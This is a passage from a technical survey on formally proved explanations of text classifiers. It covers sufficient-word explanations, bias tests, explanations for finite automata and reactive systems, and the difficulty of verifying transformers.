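The experiment shows that high precision on a sample is very weak evidence of sufficiency over a box. La Malfa and colleagues also point out that Anchors was never designed to guarantee sufficiency over a box, so the results aren't evidence that it failed at the task it was designed for.

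### Adding words to an anchor

An anchor that fails the test may need only a few more words to pass. To find them, the program searches for a lowest-cost sufficient set that includes every word of the anchor, a requirement called an include constraint. Such a set always exists because the full text contains the anchor and is sufficient. If every word has the same cost, the program adds as few words as possible.

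Suppose Anchors returns {dull} for the toy review. With the boxes used above, the program adds "moving" and obtains {dull, moving}, the same set as the unconstrained ORE. If the anchor is {film}, the program has to add "dull" and any one of "a", "but" and "moving". If it adds "moving", the result {dull, moving, film} is sufficient but not minimal, because "dull" and "moving" are enough without "film". A repaired anchor keeps every word that Anchors selected, even if the proof doesn't need it.

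Include constraints are therefore useful to someone who already relies on Anchors and wants a guarantee with few changes, but computing an ORE from scratch is a better way to find out which words are needed. The proof for the repaired explanation covers only the boxes, not the wider range of texts from which the anchor came.

### Excluding words to test for bias

Conversely, an exclude constraint requires an explanation to contain none of a given set of words. La Malfa and colleagues use it to test for bias, as defined by Adnan Darwiche and Auguste Hirth. Protected words are those that should not affect the decision, such as a director's name in a film review. A decision is biased if changing only these words, within their regions, can change the class.

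They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient set contains at least one protected word. By monotonicity, adding words to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. So if some sufficient set contains no protected words, the set of all unprotected words is also sufficient. The class then stays the same however the protected words change, and the decision is not biased. Conversely, if the decision is not biased, the set of all unprotected words is a sufficient set that contains no protected words.

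The program finds such an explanation, if one exists, by giving each protected word a cost greater than the total cost of all the unprotected words. If the lowest-cost sufficient set still contains a protected word, then every sufficient set contains at least one. By the same proof, a single sufficiency check with every unprotected word fixed is enough to determine whether such an explanation exists, without this search.

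A protected word can appear in an ORE without the decision being biased. The toy review has only one smallest explanation, {dull, moving}, but freeing "moving" alone raises the sum to at most −0.4, and freeing "dull" alone raises it to at most −0.1. The decision is therefore unbiased with respect to each word alone, but biased with respect to the two together.

In one of the paper's examples, a network reads only the first ten words of a sentence from SST, "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida". The smallest explanation at $\epsilon = 0.05$ has seven words, including the philosopher's name, "Derrida". Every sufficient set includes the name, because moving its vector by at most 0.05 can change the class even when the other nine words are fixed.

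This result is proved for the network, but "bias" may be too strong a word for it. Almost no vector in such a ball belongs to a word, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska later pointed out, so the point that changes the class may not represent another philosopher, or any word. The fragment also ends before the part of the sentence with an opinion of the film, so the network had little besides the name to base its classification on.

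A decision close to the boundary between classes will fail the test for almost any word. With balls of radius 1.1, every word of the toy review has to stay fixed, so the decision is "biased" with respect to "a" as much as to "dull". Running the same test on a few unprotected words would help show whether a decision is especially sensitive to names or sensitive to changes in almost any word.

Enlarging the region can turn an unbiased verdict into a biased one, but never the reverse. La Malfa and colleagues found bias using 27 neighbours per word in a review of an Austin Powers film, and using 375 in a review that names Salma Hayek and Julie Taymor. They had trained the vectors on sentiment, so the 375 nearest neighbours of an actor's name are words with similar associations in reviews, and many are probably not names.

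The paper's definition doesn't require nearest neighbours. The paper notes that a program can draw a box around any set of words, so an auditor could draw one around actual names. If a review contains only one protected name, the auditor can skip the boxes and run the classifier once for each of 1,000 alternative names. This takes little computation and covers every name on the list exactly. With three protected names there are a billion combinations, and a proof over boxes becomes more attractive.

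A verdict of "not biased" also applies only to one text and one region, so names outside the box could give a different result. The test also misses indirect clues, because it keeps every unprotected word fixed. If a review calls a director "she" and the classifier penalises that word, a test that protects only the director's name will not detect the penalty.

### What later work kept and changed

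The most direct successor is *VeriX* (2022), in which Wu, Wu and Barrett worked with images rather than text. They kept the term "optimal robust explanation" but required only that no feature could be removed from the explanation, because they judged hitting-set methods too hard to finish on large networks and images. They also gave every feature the same cost and extended the definition to networks that predict a number, where a sufficient set has to keep the output within a chosen distance of its original value.

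VeriX returns a counterexample for each feature it keeps, without extra computation, because the verifier already produced one when the check failed. A text version could do the same, but each counterexample would be a list of vectors that may not map back to words. Wu and colleagues describe the neighbour boxes for text as discrete because they come from a finite set of words. That fits the idea behind the boxes better than their definition, under which a box also contains all the points between those words' embeddings.

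*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) generalizes the connection with robustness. Any tool that can find adversarial examples within a bounded distance, or prove that none exist, can serve as the sufficiency check for an abductive explanation. Better robustness tools therefore lead to better explanations for any model the tools can handle.

For text, some later methods accept weaker guarantees in exchange for wider use. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) certify explanations by sampling, without access to the model's internals, and test their method on images and language. Bassan and colleagues trained BERT to select its own sufficient words but did not prove that the selected words suffice under all replacements of the others. Work on proofs has also continued. The method from Bassan and colleagues that checks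 a smaller network first has a proposed extension to language, though its main experiments use images.

The networks that La Malfa and colleagues explained were tiny even for 2021. GPT-3, released the year before, has 175 billion parameters, roughly nine million times as many as they had. Verification research has since turned to transformers, the architecture GPT-3 uses, as in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026), but computing an ORE requires many verification proofs for each text.

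## Insertions, deletions and inputs of varying length

Padding short texts with filler words gives every text the same list of positions, so the usual definition of a sufficient set applies. But the proof then covers only texts in which each fixed word stays in its position, and people who rewrite a sentence often add or remove words, which shifts the words that follow.

Suppose a program pads "a dull but moving film" to seven positions. Deleting "but" shifts "moving" from position 4 to 3 and "film" from 5 to 4. An explanation that fixes "moving" in position 4 therefore doesn't cover the shorter review. An explanation that fixes only "dull" covers it if "moving" can replace "but", "film" can replace "moving" and a filler can replace "film". A list of synonyms would rarely allow all three replacements.

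A program could instead replace "but" with a filler, so that the later words stay in place. But if the network saw fillers only at the end of texts during training, it may give a different output for the review with a filler in the middle than for the review with "but" deleted. Allowing words to replace the fillers at the end covers longer texts, but only those with the extra words at the end.

### Explanations as sets of strings

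Cuartas Granada and colleagues define an explanation as a set of strings, which computer scientists call a language. They explain the decisions of finite automata, which are machines with a finite number of states. An automaton starts in one state and reads a string one character at a time. Each character moves it to a next state, and it accepts the string if it ends in a state marked as accepting. It is deterministic if there is at most one next state for each combination of current state and character. A regular expression is a compact pattern for the strings an automaton accepts. For example, `bc+` means a "b" followed by one or more "c"s.

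Let $L$ be the set of strings that the automaton accepts, and let $w$ be one of them. A candidate language $X$ is sufficient if

$$w \in X \quad \text{and} \quad X \subseteq L.$$

An abductive explanation is a sufficient candidate that is not contained in any larger sufficient candidate. It is maximal rather than minimal because fixing fewer characters gives a larger set of strings. A contrastive explanation is a candidate that contains $w$ and at least one rejected string, and contains no smaller candidate that does the same. To explain a rejection, a program swaps the roles of accepted and rejected strings.

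Cuartas Granada and colleagues build each candidate language from $w$ by fixing some characters and freeing the others. They restrict the candidates because, if every language that an automaton can recognise were allowed, the largest sufficient one would be $L$ itself, and the explanation would only restate that the automaton accepts $w$. They study three rules for what a free character may become. The table shows what each rule covers when the first and last characters of "accc" stay fixed.

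| A free character may become | Strings covered |
|---|---|
| exactly one character | the 676 four-letter strings that start with "a" and end with "c" |
| one or more characters | all such strings of four or more letters |
| any number of characters, including none | all such strings of two or more letters |

The first rule gives the ordinary definition for a fixed list of features. The other two allow insertions, and the last also allows deletions.

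### A worked example

One of their automata accepts the strings that match `abcd+`, `ab[c-z]e+`, `bc+da` or `bc+`, where `[c-z]` means any letter from "c" to "z". It rejects "accc". If each free character must be replaced by exactly one character, the rejection has two abductive explanations. Fixing characters 1 and 2 is enough because no accepted string starts with "ac". Fixing characters 1 and 4 is enough because every accepted string that starts with "a" has "d" or "e" as its fourth character.

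There are also two contrastive explanations. Freeing character 1 allows "bccc", and freeing characters 2 and 4 allows "abcd".

The program finds all four with a hitting-set loop. Each round picks a minimal set of characters to free that shares a character with every abductive explanation found so far and contains no known contrastive explanation. If freeing the set makes an accepted string possible, the set is a new contrastive explanation. Otherwise, the deletion algorithm shrinks the set of characters still fixed to an abductive explanation.

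| Round | Characters freed | Accepted string | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | abductive, {1, 4} |
| 2 | 1 | bccc | contrastive, {1} |
| 3 | 4 | none | abductive, {1, 2} |
| 4 | 2, 4 | abcd | contrastive, {2, 4} |

No candidates remain to propose after round 4. Formal feature attribution gives character 1 a score of 1, characters 2 and 4 a score of 0.5 each, and character 3 a score of 0.

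An automaton's path through its states is not always enough to explain its decision. In another example from the paper, the third letter of "bbbbb" is enough by itself for the automaton to accept the string, since it accepts every five-letter string with a "b" in that position. The path suggests that the first two letters are the reason, because the automaton reaches an accepting state after reading them and stays there.

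Programs that compute edit distance, the smallest number of changes that would reverse a decision, don't show why the decision was made either. Suppose an automaton accepts only strings with ten "a"s in a row. A string of 20 "b"s is ten replacements away from acceptance, but the two "b"s in the middle are enough to guarantee rejection, whatever the other 18 characters are.

### When a free character can grow or disappear

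For "accc", the two abductive explanations stay the same under all three rules. No accepted string of any length starts with "ac", and none starts with "a" and ends with "c".

This isn't always so. The same automaton rejects "ceccd", and the "e" in position 2 guarantees this if each free character becomes exactly one character. If a free character can become several, the first "c" can turn into "ab" and the later characters into "e"s. The result, "abeeee", still has the fixed "e" and matches `ab[c-z]e+`, so fixing the "e" alone is no longer enough. Fixing the "e" and any one of the three characters after it is enough, because no accepted string has a "c" after an "e", and none that contains an "e" ends in "d". The first "c" is a separate explanation that holds under every rule, since no accepted string starts with "c".

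Making the rule more permissive, like enlarging a region of embedding space, only adds cases that the proof must cover. Every explanation under the more permissive rule therefore contains one that holds under the stricter rule, so loosening the rule can lengthen the smallest explanation but can't shorten it.

It can grow a lot. Consider an automaton that accepts a string if its 20th character from the end is "a". When the length is fixed, that one character explains the decision. If free characters can multiply, a free character after the "a" could change which character is 20th from the end, so the explanation must fix all of the last 20. (A deterministic automaton for this language needs at least $2^{20}$ states, or more than a million, so following its path would help even less.)

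Contrastive explanations can instead be smaller, because one free character can be replaced by several. Cuartas Granada and colleagues give the example of a path through a maze, written as a string of moves, that fails to reach the exit. If each free move must be replaced by exactly one move, the smallest contrastive explanation frees moves 8, 11 and 13. If a free move can be replaced by several, freeing move 13 is enough.

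The same definitions apply to text if we treat each word as a character. Suppose an automaton classifies a review as negative whenever it contains "dull". With a fixed length, the explanation of "a dull but moving film" covers only five-word texts whose second word is "dull". When a free word can become any number of words, including none, the same highlighted word covers every text that contains "dull", which is how most readers would understand the highlight.

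A classifier that adds up evidence behaves differently. The toy review's sum is −1, and a review is classified as positive if its sum is above 0. When each free position could hold only its original word or one that contributes at most 0.3, "dull" alone was sufficient. But if a free position can keep its word and gain four others that contribute 0.3 each, the sum rises to 0.2. This can happen at any position, so only the trivial explanation is left.

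Even the most permissive rule excludes some ordinary edits. It allows insertions only at free positions, so a word can't go between two neighbouring fixed words, and fixed words must stay in order. These restrictions guarantee that an explanation always exists, since fixing every word leaves only the original text. If a writer could add four mildly positive words anywhere in the toy review, the class could change even with all five original words fixed, and the decision would have no explanation.

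### What the computation costs

For a deterministic automaton, the sufficiency check is a test of whether one language contains another. A program runs the automaton alongside a second one that recognises the candidate strings, and looks for a candidate that the first automaton rejects. If the classifier has $m$ states, the string has $n$ characters and the alphabet is $\Sigma$, there are roughly $mn$ pairs of states to examine, with up to $|\Sigma|$ moves from each. The deletion algorithm makes $n$ such checks, so computing one abductive explanation takes time

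$$O(|\Sigma|\, m\, n^2)$$

under any of the three rules. This is polynomial, unlike the worst-case time of any known method for neural networks.

Starting from a regular expression can make the problem much harder, because the smallest equivalent deterministic automaton may be exponentially larger. Under the rule that allows any number of characters, the empty set is sufficient exactly when the expression matches every string. Deciding whether it does is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computing even one explanation is therefore PSPACE-hard.

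Cuartas Granada and colleagues timed the search for all explanations of a decision, with a ten-minute limit. They used four kinds of data and kept the input length fixed in the main experiments.

| Task | Automata | Strings |
|---|---|---|
| Packet inspection (finding malicious network traffic) | one, combining 98 patterns | 4 to 2,557 characters |
| Random patterns | 64 | 100 to 1,000 characters |
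| DNA motifs (recurring patterns) | patterns from 25 datasets | 810 sequences of 62 to 2,000 letters |
| Mazes | 861, from 10 by 10 to 50 by 50 cells | five failed paths per maze |

The automata had between 10 and 2,500 states, except the one for packet inspection, which had 30,590 states and more than 2.7 million transitions. That automaton was nondeterministic, and the software could not convert it to a deterministic one, so the polynomial bound above does not cover it. The program still handled many of the packet-inspection strings, especially when it first listed every character that forms a contrastive explanation by itself.

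For the decisions it finished, the program took 19 to 24 seconds on average, depending on the search strategy. Each decision had, on average, 50 abductive explanations of 11 characters each and 255 contrastive explanations of 15 characters each. The program reached the time limit on about 1,000 of the maze paths. It also reached the limit on some of the rejected strings in the random-pattern test, by which point the better strategies had found about 52,000 abductive explanations per string.

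Such numbers arise because the number of hitting sets multiplies when contrastive explanations share no characters. Thirteen disjoint pairs of characters, for example, produce $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ abductive explanations. When free moves in the mazes could multiply, contrastive explanations outnumbered abductive ones instead, with hundreds or thousands per path compared with about five or six.

These experiments measured speed, and Cuartas Granada and colleagues state that they did not aim to test whether the explanations are meaningful to people. Computing the attribution scores requires the complete list of explanations, so the time limit matters more for them than for a single explanation.

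### Words that move in a neural classifier

The language check works because an automaton summarises everything it has read in one of a known list of states. A neural text classifier has no such list. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether a program can decide whether there is a text that makes a transformer encoder give a particular output. One of its examples is finding the smallest set of suspicious words that always makes a spam filter flag a message, wherever the words occur and however long the message is. To show that a set of words isn't enough, a program has to find a message that contains them all but isn't flagged.

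They prove that no program can answer the question correctly for every encoder in an idealised class that has exact arithmetic and very informative position vectors. The question becomes decidable if the encoder uses a fixed number of bits per number, as real ones do, but answering it can still take exponential time or longer. Limiting the text length also makes the question decidable, and it is then NP-complete if the length limit itself counts towards the size of the problem.

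Insertions and deletions also shift the words that come after them, and in the encoders that Sälzer and colleagues define, a word's input vector depends on both the word and its position. Adding "honestly" to the front of the toy review moves "dull" to position 3 and gives it a different vector, which may lie outside the region that a proof allowed for it. With up to three insertions or deletions, "dull" could end up in any position from 1 to 5, so fixing the word would mean allowing five vectors.

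A program could instead run a separate fixed-length proof for each arrangement. A single check that "dull" is sufficient anywhere in a text of up to 50 words would then need 1,275 proofs, one for each combination of length and position. A single check would need 20,825 proofs for two fixed words with any number of words around and between them, and 249,900 for three.

Limiting the number of edits makes the problem smaller. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) studies whether a classifier predicts the same class for every string within $k$ edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. In the toy review, suppose a writer can make three edits and any new word contributes at most 0.3. With "dull" fixed, the sum can reach at most −0.1, so "dull" is sufficient again.

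Certificates of this kind already exist for classifiers that average over random deletions. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes each item of a sequence with probability $p$, runs the original classifier on many shortened versions and averages the results. If the averaged classifier gives the class a confidence of $\mu$, then after $r$ edits the confidence is at least

$$\mu - 1 + p^r.$$

With $p = 0.9$, $\mu = 0.98$ and a threshold of 0.5, no six edits can change the class, because the bound is then about 0.51. The program estimates $\mu$ from samples, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

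*CERT-ED* (2024) derives a similar certificate for text. Its bound is lowest when all the edits are replacements, which makes sense because a replacement has the same effect as a deletion and an insertion but counts as one edit. Both certificates certify robustness. For an explanation, a program would have to keep some words fixed and count edits only to the rest. The guarantee would still apply to the averaged classifier, not the original.

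### Networks that work step by step

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time. It combines each word's vector with a state vector carried over from the previous words, so it can process a text of any length with the same weights. The network resembles a finite automaton, except that its state is a vector of real numbers instead of one of a finite set of states.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, extended abductive explanations to networks that act repeatedly, such as one that steers a robot. At step $i$ the network $N$ sees a state $s_i$ and chooses an action $a_i$. A transition relation $T$ specifies which states can follow. An explanation is a list of feature sets $E_1, \dots, E_k$, one per step, such that for all states $x_1, \dots, x_k$

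$$\Big[\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k-1} T(x_i, N(x_i), x_{i+1}) \land \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} \bigwedge_{j \in E_i} (x_i^j = s_i^j)\Big] \rightarrow \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k} N(x_i) = a_i,$$

where $x_i^j$ is feature $j$ at step $i$. In their small example, the third feature guarantees the action at each of two steps, and the transition relation keeps that feature constant. Fixing it at the first step is therefore enough for both.

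The direct way to check an explanation is to join $k$ copies of the network into one large network, which makes each proof much harder. Bassan and colleagues instead free features one step at a time and keep every later step fixed. If freeing a feature at the current step changes any action, it must change the action at that step, so the verifier needs only one copy of the network.

They tested this on an agent that moves around a grid and sees eight features at each step, in runs of up to 14 steps. The table shows the results for minimal explanations.

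| Method | Average time | Average features | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in one large network | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Each step explained separately | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| One step at a time, with transitions | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |

Explaining each step separately is sound but ignores the transitions, so the combined explanation can contain unnecessary features. The search for a smallest explanation worked backwards from contrastive explanations. It took 39 seconds on average, produced explanations of seven features and solved 99.7% of the runs, compared with 29.8% for the large network.

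Bassan and colleagues say their approach could be extended to recurrent networks, but they didn't test it on any. The approach fixes the number of steps, the features at each step and the transition relation in advance. If each step were a word, inserting a word would add a step, and the proof wouldn't cover the longer text. For another kind of network that runs over time, *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) explains the output at one chosen moment using only the inputs at that moment. For a text, that would mean explaining the final class by the last word alone.

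Fixing the length can also produce explanations that depend on where the sequence stops. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* explains why a recorded sequence of events satisfies or breaks a rule. In its example, a delivery robot with a low battery must charge at the next step. A low battery at the second of two steps guarantees a violation because there is no next step, but in a three-step sequence the robot could still charge. However, fixing the length lowers the complexity of finding a sequence that obeys a rule from PSPACE-complete to NP-complete. On real records of business and hospital processes, the paper's program found a first abductive explanation in 0.09 seconds on average, but listed every explanation for only about 30% of the 3,422 cases within the limit of 10 seconds of processor time.

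Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, remove the limit on length. They study systems that run forever, and their explanations can be patterns over time as well as lists of events. One example is a system that shares a resource between two users and grants every request from user 1. In a run where user 1 keeps asking, the most general explanation of why user 1 eventually gets access is "user 1 asks at some point". This is similar to explaining a text's classification by saying that the word "dull" appears somewhere in it. But their method needs a complete description of the system as a finite set of states and transitions, and even checking a proposed explanation is PSPACE-complete.

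A trained recurrent network doesn't come with such a description. Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks, and *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs* (2020) is an early attempt to explain these networks through formal languages. The exact methods for strings of any length can be applied to an extracted automaton, but the resulting proof is about the automaton. It holds for the network only if the two agree on every string the explanation covers.

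## Transformers and the cost of a proof

Most text classifiers are now transformers, and proofs about them are harder even when the number of words is fixed. A sufficiency check has to bound the class scores over every allowed value of the free words. This is hard in a ReLU network because many neurons may be on or off. A transformer also multiplies pairs of varying quantities, applies a softmax (the exponentials and division that turn scores into attention weights), and normalises each vector, rescaling it by an amount that depends on the vector.

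### Why attention loosens the bounds

A ReLU network multiplies varying numbers only by fixed weights. If $x$ varies over a range of width 1, $3x$ varies over a range of width 3. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and both can vary if the words they come from are free.

In a simple example, a text has two words, and each word's vector is a single number that also serves as its query, key and value. The first word's number, $x_1$, can be anything from 0 to 1, and the second's, $x_2$, anything from 1 to 2. At the second position, attention gives the first word a score of $x_2x_1$ and the second a score of $x_2^2$, turns the scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the two values.

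| Quantity | Range from intervals | True range |
|---|---|---|
| Score of word 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Score of word 2 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| Difference between the scores | −4 to 1 | −4 to 0 |
| Weight on word 1 | 0.02 to 0.73 | 0.02 to 0.50 |
| Output | 0.27 to 2.70 | 0.73 to 1.96 |

The range for the output is twice as wide as it should be. Its upper end, 2.70, is impossible because the average of two numbers that are at most 2 can't exceed 2. The ranges for the separate scores are correct, but combining them allows $x_2$ to be 2 in one score and 1 in the other. The calculation also lets the two weights add up to more than 1.

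The next layer starts from these widened ranges. Fixing a word doesn't help much there, because in an encoder a single free word makes the vector at every position vary from the second layer on, so both factors of every product vary.

### Bounds that keep track of the words

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, introduced the approach that later verifiers build on. They bound each product from above and below by a plane, which is a linear function of the two factors, instead of by two numbers. If $q$ lies between $q^L$ and $q^U$, and $k$ between $k^L$ and $k^U$, then

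$$qk \le k^U q + q^L k - q^L k^U.$$

For the score $x_2x_1$ in the two-word text, this upper bound is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Because it still contains $x_1$ and $x_2$, later steps can cancel terms that the intervals would have counted twice. The program also bounds the exponentials and the division with linear functions, and carries these bounds through to the class scores.

DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) uses zonotopes, which describe a region by its centre and a list of shared sources of variation, and so also record which numbers vary together. A 2023 method computes exact answers for transformers that replace softmax with a simpler function, but it handles only smaller models.

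*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* starts from the fact that a second plane is equally valid. For the same score, it is $2x_1$. When both words are 1, the true product is 1, and the two planes give 1 and 2. When $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$, the true product is 0, and they give 1 and 0. Taking the lower plane at each point would be best, but the result is no longer linear, and following both planes through every product would multiply the cases exponentially. The paper's method, BuFFeT, rewrites the minimum of two planes $A$ and $B$ as

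$$\min(A, B) = A - \mathrm{ReLU}(A - B).$$

For any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, ReLU is at least $\alpha$ times its input, so $(1-\alpha)A + \alpha B$ is also a valid upper bound. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Shi and colleagues' plane. One version of BuFFeT uses a quick rule to choose 0 or 1 for each product. The other tunes all the values of $\alpha$ together, much as training tunes weights, and stops as soon as the proof succeeds.

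The experiments covered ten sentiment classifiers trained on film-review sentences (SST) or Yelp reviews. Eight were encoders with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT. The classifiers were about 81% to 83% accurate on SST and 91% on Yelp. Each of the 1,400 tasks was to find the largest radius within which one word's vector could move, with the other words fixed, without changing the class.

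With one layer, BuFFeT did about as well as the 2020 method. In the best cases, the tuned version verified radii 3.6 times as large with six layers and about 2.7 times as large with TinyBERT. In a smaller test on a three-layer network at a fixed radius, tuning raised the proved lower bound on the predicted class's lead by less than 0.5% on average. A better bound on the softmax raised it by 1.2%, and the two together raised it by 1.6%.

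The paper reports radii and running times, not the share of texts certified, so its results can't be compared with Jia and colleagues' certified rates. It acknowledges the embedding gap. The eight standard encoders used a simplified normalisation that leaves out the variance, which avoids division by a varying number.

### How hard the question is in principle

Ataei (2026) argues in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the difficulty comes from the products, not the softmax. The problem studied is how large a single attention head's output can become along a chosen direction. It is already NP-hard when two words vary within boxes and one of them supplies the query. The proof encodes the problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. When the scores can vary by a moderate amount, no fast method can even guarantee an upper bound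 within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P equals NP.

The problem becomes easy when the query is fixed. Let $s_j$ be the score of word $j$ and $h_j$ its value along the chosen direction. The output is a weighted average of the values, and it can reach a level $\lambda$ exactly when some allowed input satisfies

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j - \lambda) \ge 0.$$

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one word, so a program can find the worst choice for each word separately. If every word comes from a list of substitutes, the program can repeat this search for each candidate query word. With five candidates at each of ten positions, it computes about 250 scores instead of checking nearly ten million texts.

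Boxes are convenient for ReLU verifiers, but for an attention head, a question that is easy to answer over real words becomes NP-hard over boxes. The easy method for real words covers only one head. After the first layer, each vector depends on the whole text, so the number of possible vectors at a position can grow to nearly ten million.

Ataei also derives a bound for boxes and balls and tests it on all the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. The bound was tighter than standard linear bounds on every one, typically by a factor of four to twenty. This shows that, at least within a single head, much of the looseness in current verifiers comes from their method rather than from the model.

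Checking sufficiency for a whole network means determining whether any allowed text gets another class. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that deciding whether a transformer avoids a given output on every text of bounded length is coNP-complete. The problem is coNP-complete even for transformers with two single-head attention layers and no normalisation or feed-forward layers. Transformers are harder to check than ReLU networks in practice because of their size and how quickly the bounds loosen. Worst-case theory doesn't account for this difference, since the sufficiency check for ReLU networks is in the same complexity class.

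Without a length limit, the question can be undecidable. The same paper cites a 2026 proof that no program can always tell whether a two-layer softmax transformer accepts any text at all, and notes that the one-layer case is open. For encoders that store each number in a fixed number of bits, Sälzer and colleagues found cases that are decidable but NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers can be checked in exponential time.

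Proving that two transformers agree on every text can be harder still. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that this is EXPSPACE-complete when each position attends to exactly one other, so it can require exponential memory. This makes it harder to justify explaining a simpler model and transferring the explanation to the original.

### A hundred checks for one review

The BuFFeT tasks let only one word's vector move, and only slightly. Checking a five-word explanation of a 100-word review means letting the other 95 words vary at once, each within a region large enough to contain the vectors of the words that might replace it.

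The deletion algorithm also needs 100 checks for that review, one per word. According to Bassan's *Formal XAI*, the largest networks that verifiers could handle grew from fewer than 100 neurons in 2017 to about ten million in 2023–2025, which is still too few for leading models.

The average times reported for BuFFeT on Yelp reviews, multiplied by 100, give a rough estimate for one explanation.

| Network | 2020 method, one task | 100 tasks | Tuned BuFFeT, one task | 100 tasks |
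|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.08 s | 8 s | 2.68 s | 4.5 min |
| Three layers | 0.92 s | 1.5 min | 77.61 s | 2.2 h |
| Six layers | 8.05 s | 13 min | 673.42 s | 18.7 h |
| TinyBERT | 2.29 s | 4 min | 175.38 s | 4.9 h |

The estimate could be too high, because each reported time seems to include a search over several radii, while an explanation needs only one check per word at a chosen radius. It could also be too low, because the reported tasks let only one word vary, and the reviews may have been shorter than 100 words.

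Even so, running time is probably a smaller problem than loose bounds, since 13 minutes or even a day is acceptable for an important decision. The bounds loosen as more words become free. If a verifier can never complete a proof with more than ten free words, the deletion algorithm returns at least 90 of the 100 words, even if five would have been enough. Testing words in groups, as VeriX+ does with pixels, reduces the number of checks only if the verifier can prove that whole groups can be free.

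A brief search of research preprints found no proved abductive explanation of a transformer text classifier, though one may exist. The closest proved results are the optimal robust explanations of La Malfa and colleagues, for small networks without attention layers. Existing tools could probably handle a one-layer encoder and a short sentence if the regions are small, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

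### Accepting an incomplete check

The simplest workaround is to use linear bounds and accept that, as with images, the explanation may include words kept only because a proof failed.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines "verifier-optimal" explanations, which depend on the verifier as well as the network, and tests them on images. Each explanation sorts the features into three groups, one of which contains the features that the verifier has proved are not needed. If the verifier is complete, a verifier-optimal explanation is an ordinary optimal robust explanation.

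For text, it would be useful to distinguish highlighted words for which the verifier found a counterexample from those for which its check was inconclusive. If the check was inconclusive for 85 of 90 highlighted words, a reader would know that the explanation's length was due more to the verifier's limits than to the classifier.

### Explaining a stand-in

An automaton is much easier to check than a transformer, and it can handle texts of any length. In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) propose replacing a one-layer decoder with a weighted automaton, which gives every string a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. To compute that number, the automaton multiplies the weights along each path through its states and adds the results.

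The construction first computes attention step by step, keeping a running total of the exponentials and a running average of the values. As printed, it divides by the total again at the end, which appears to be a slip, because the running average is already normalised. A larger difficulty is that the computation needs the query from the start, but the query comes from the last word, which a machine reading from left to right reaches only at the end. Keeping a separate copy of the computation for each possible last word would solve this.

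To build the automaton, a program fills in a table. Each row is a possible beginning of a text, each column is a possible ending, and each cell holds the model's output for the two joined together. If every row is a combination of a few basic rows, a small automaton reproduces the outputs exactly up to a chosen length. Otherwise, the automaton's error depends on how well combinations of a few rows approximate the table.

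The table grows exponentially with that length. For a 30,000-word vocabulary and beginnings and endings of up to two words, it has about 900 million rows and as many columns. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented them from trying the method on real transformers. If someone built an automaton with a known error bound, an explanation proved for the automaton would also hold for the transformer whenever the automaton's output stayed further from the class threshold than that bound.

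In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) use short programs in C-RASP, a language based on counting. A C-RASP program can count the positive and negative words in a review and return "negative" if there are at least as many negative words as positive ones. Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for describing streams of data, and pass them to an existing checker, Kind2.

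The checker can test whether one program accepts every text that another accepts. For the counting classifier, the claim that every review containing "dull" is negative is false, because a review with "dull" and two positive words is a counterexample. But every review containing "dull" and no positive words is negative, whatever its length. Claims about which words a review contains also avoid the problem of words that change position.

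Their method learns the programs from examples by local search. Learning and checking together took at most 300 seconds per benchmark, but some questions about C-RASP are undecidable, so the checker may never reach an answer. A program learned from examples may also disagree with the transformer on other texts. Jiang and colleagues point out that existing translations from transformers to C-RASP work only for idealised models, so an explanation of a learned program isn't a proved explanation of a trained transformer.

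### Listing the prompts and rebuilding the model

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gives exact proofs about a network roughly the size of GPT-2 small, but they cover only 1,280 prompts, listed in advance. In the main task, the network chooses a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation.

To make the proofs manageable, Somani changed the model in several steps:

- Sparsemax, which is built from straight-line pieces and can give a word a weight of exactly zero, replaced softmax.
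- A leaky form of ReLU replaced GPT-2's smooth activation function.
- A further training run removed normalisation.
- Short programs that select words by their identity and position replaced the attention heads in the part of the network to be verified, which removed the products of queries and keys.

The first three changes raised the model's average prediction loss from 3.134 to 3.206, a 7% increase in perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. Installing the programs was harder. In small-scale tests, further training restored the right answers, but the model's computation bypassed the new programs. Somani therefore trained only the parts of the larger model that read the programs' output.

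The resulting circuit, a small part of the network that performs the task by itself, has three connections. In about 67 seconds, the verifier proved four properties over the listed prompts:

- The circuit always makes the same choice as a simple reference program.
- Changes that are irrelevant to the task never alter the choice.
- Each connection is needed for at least some prompts.
- Small changes to the circuit's final internal vector never alter the choice.

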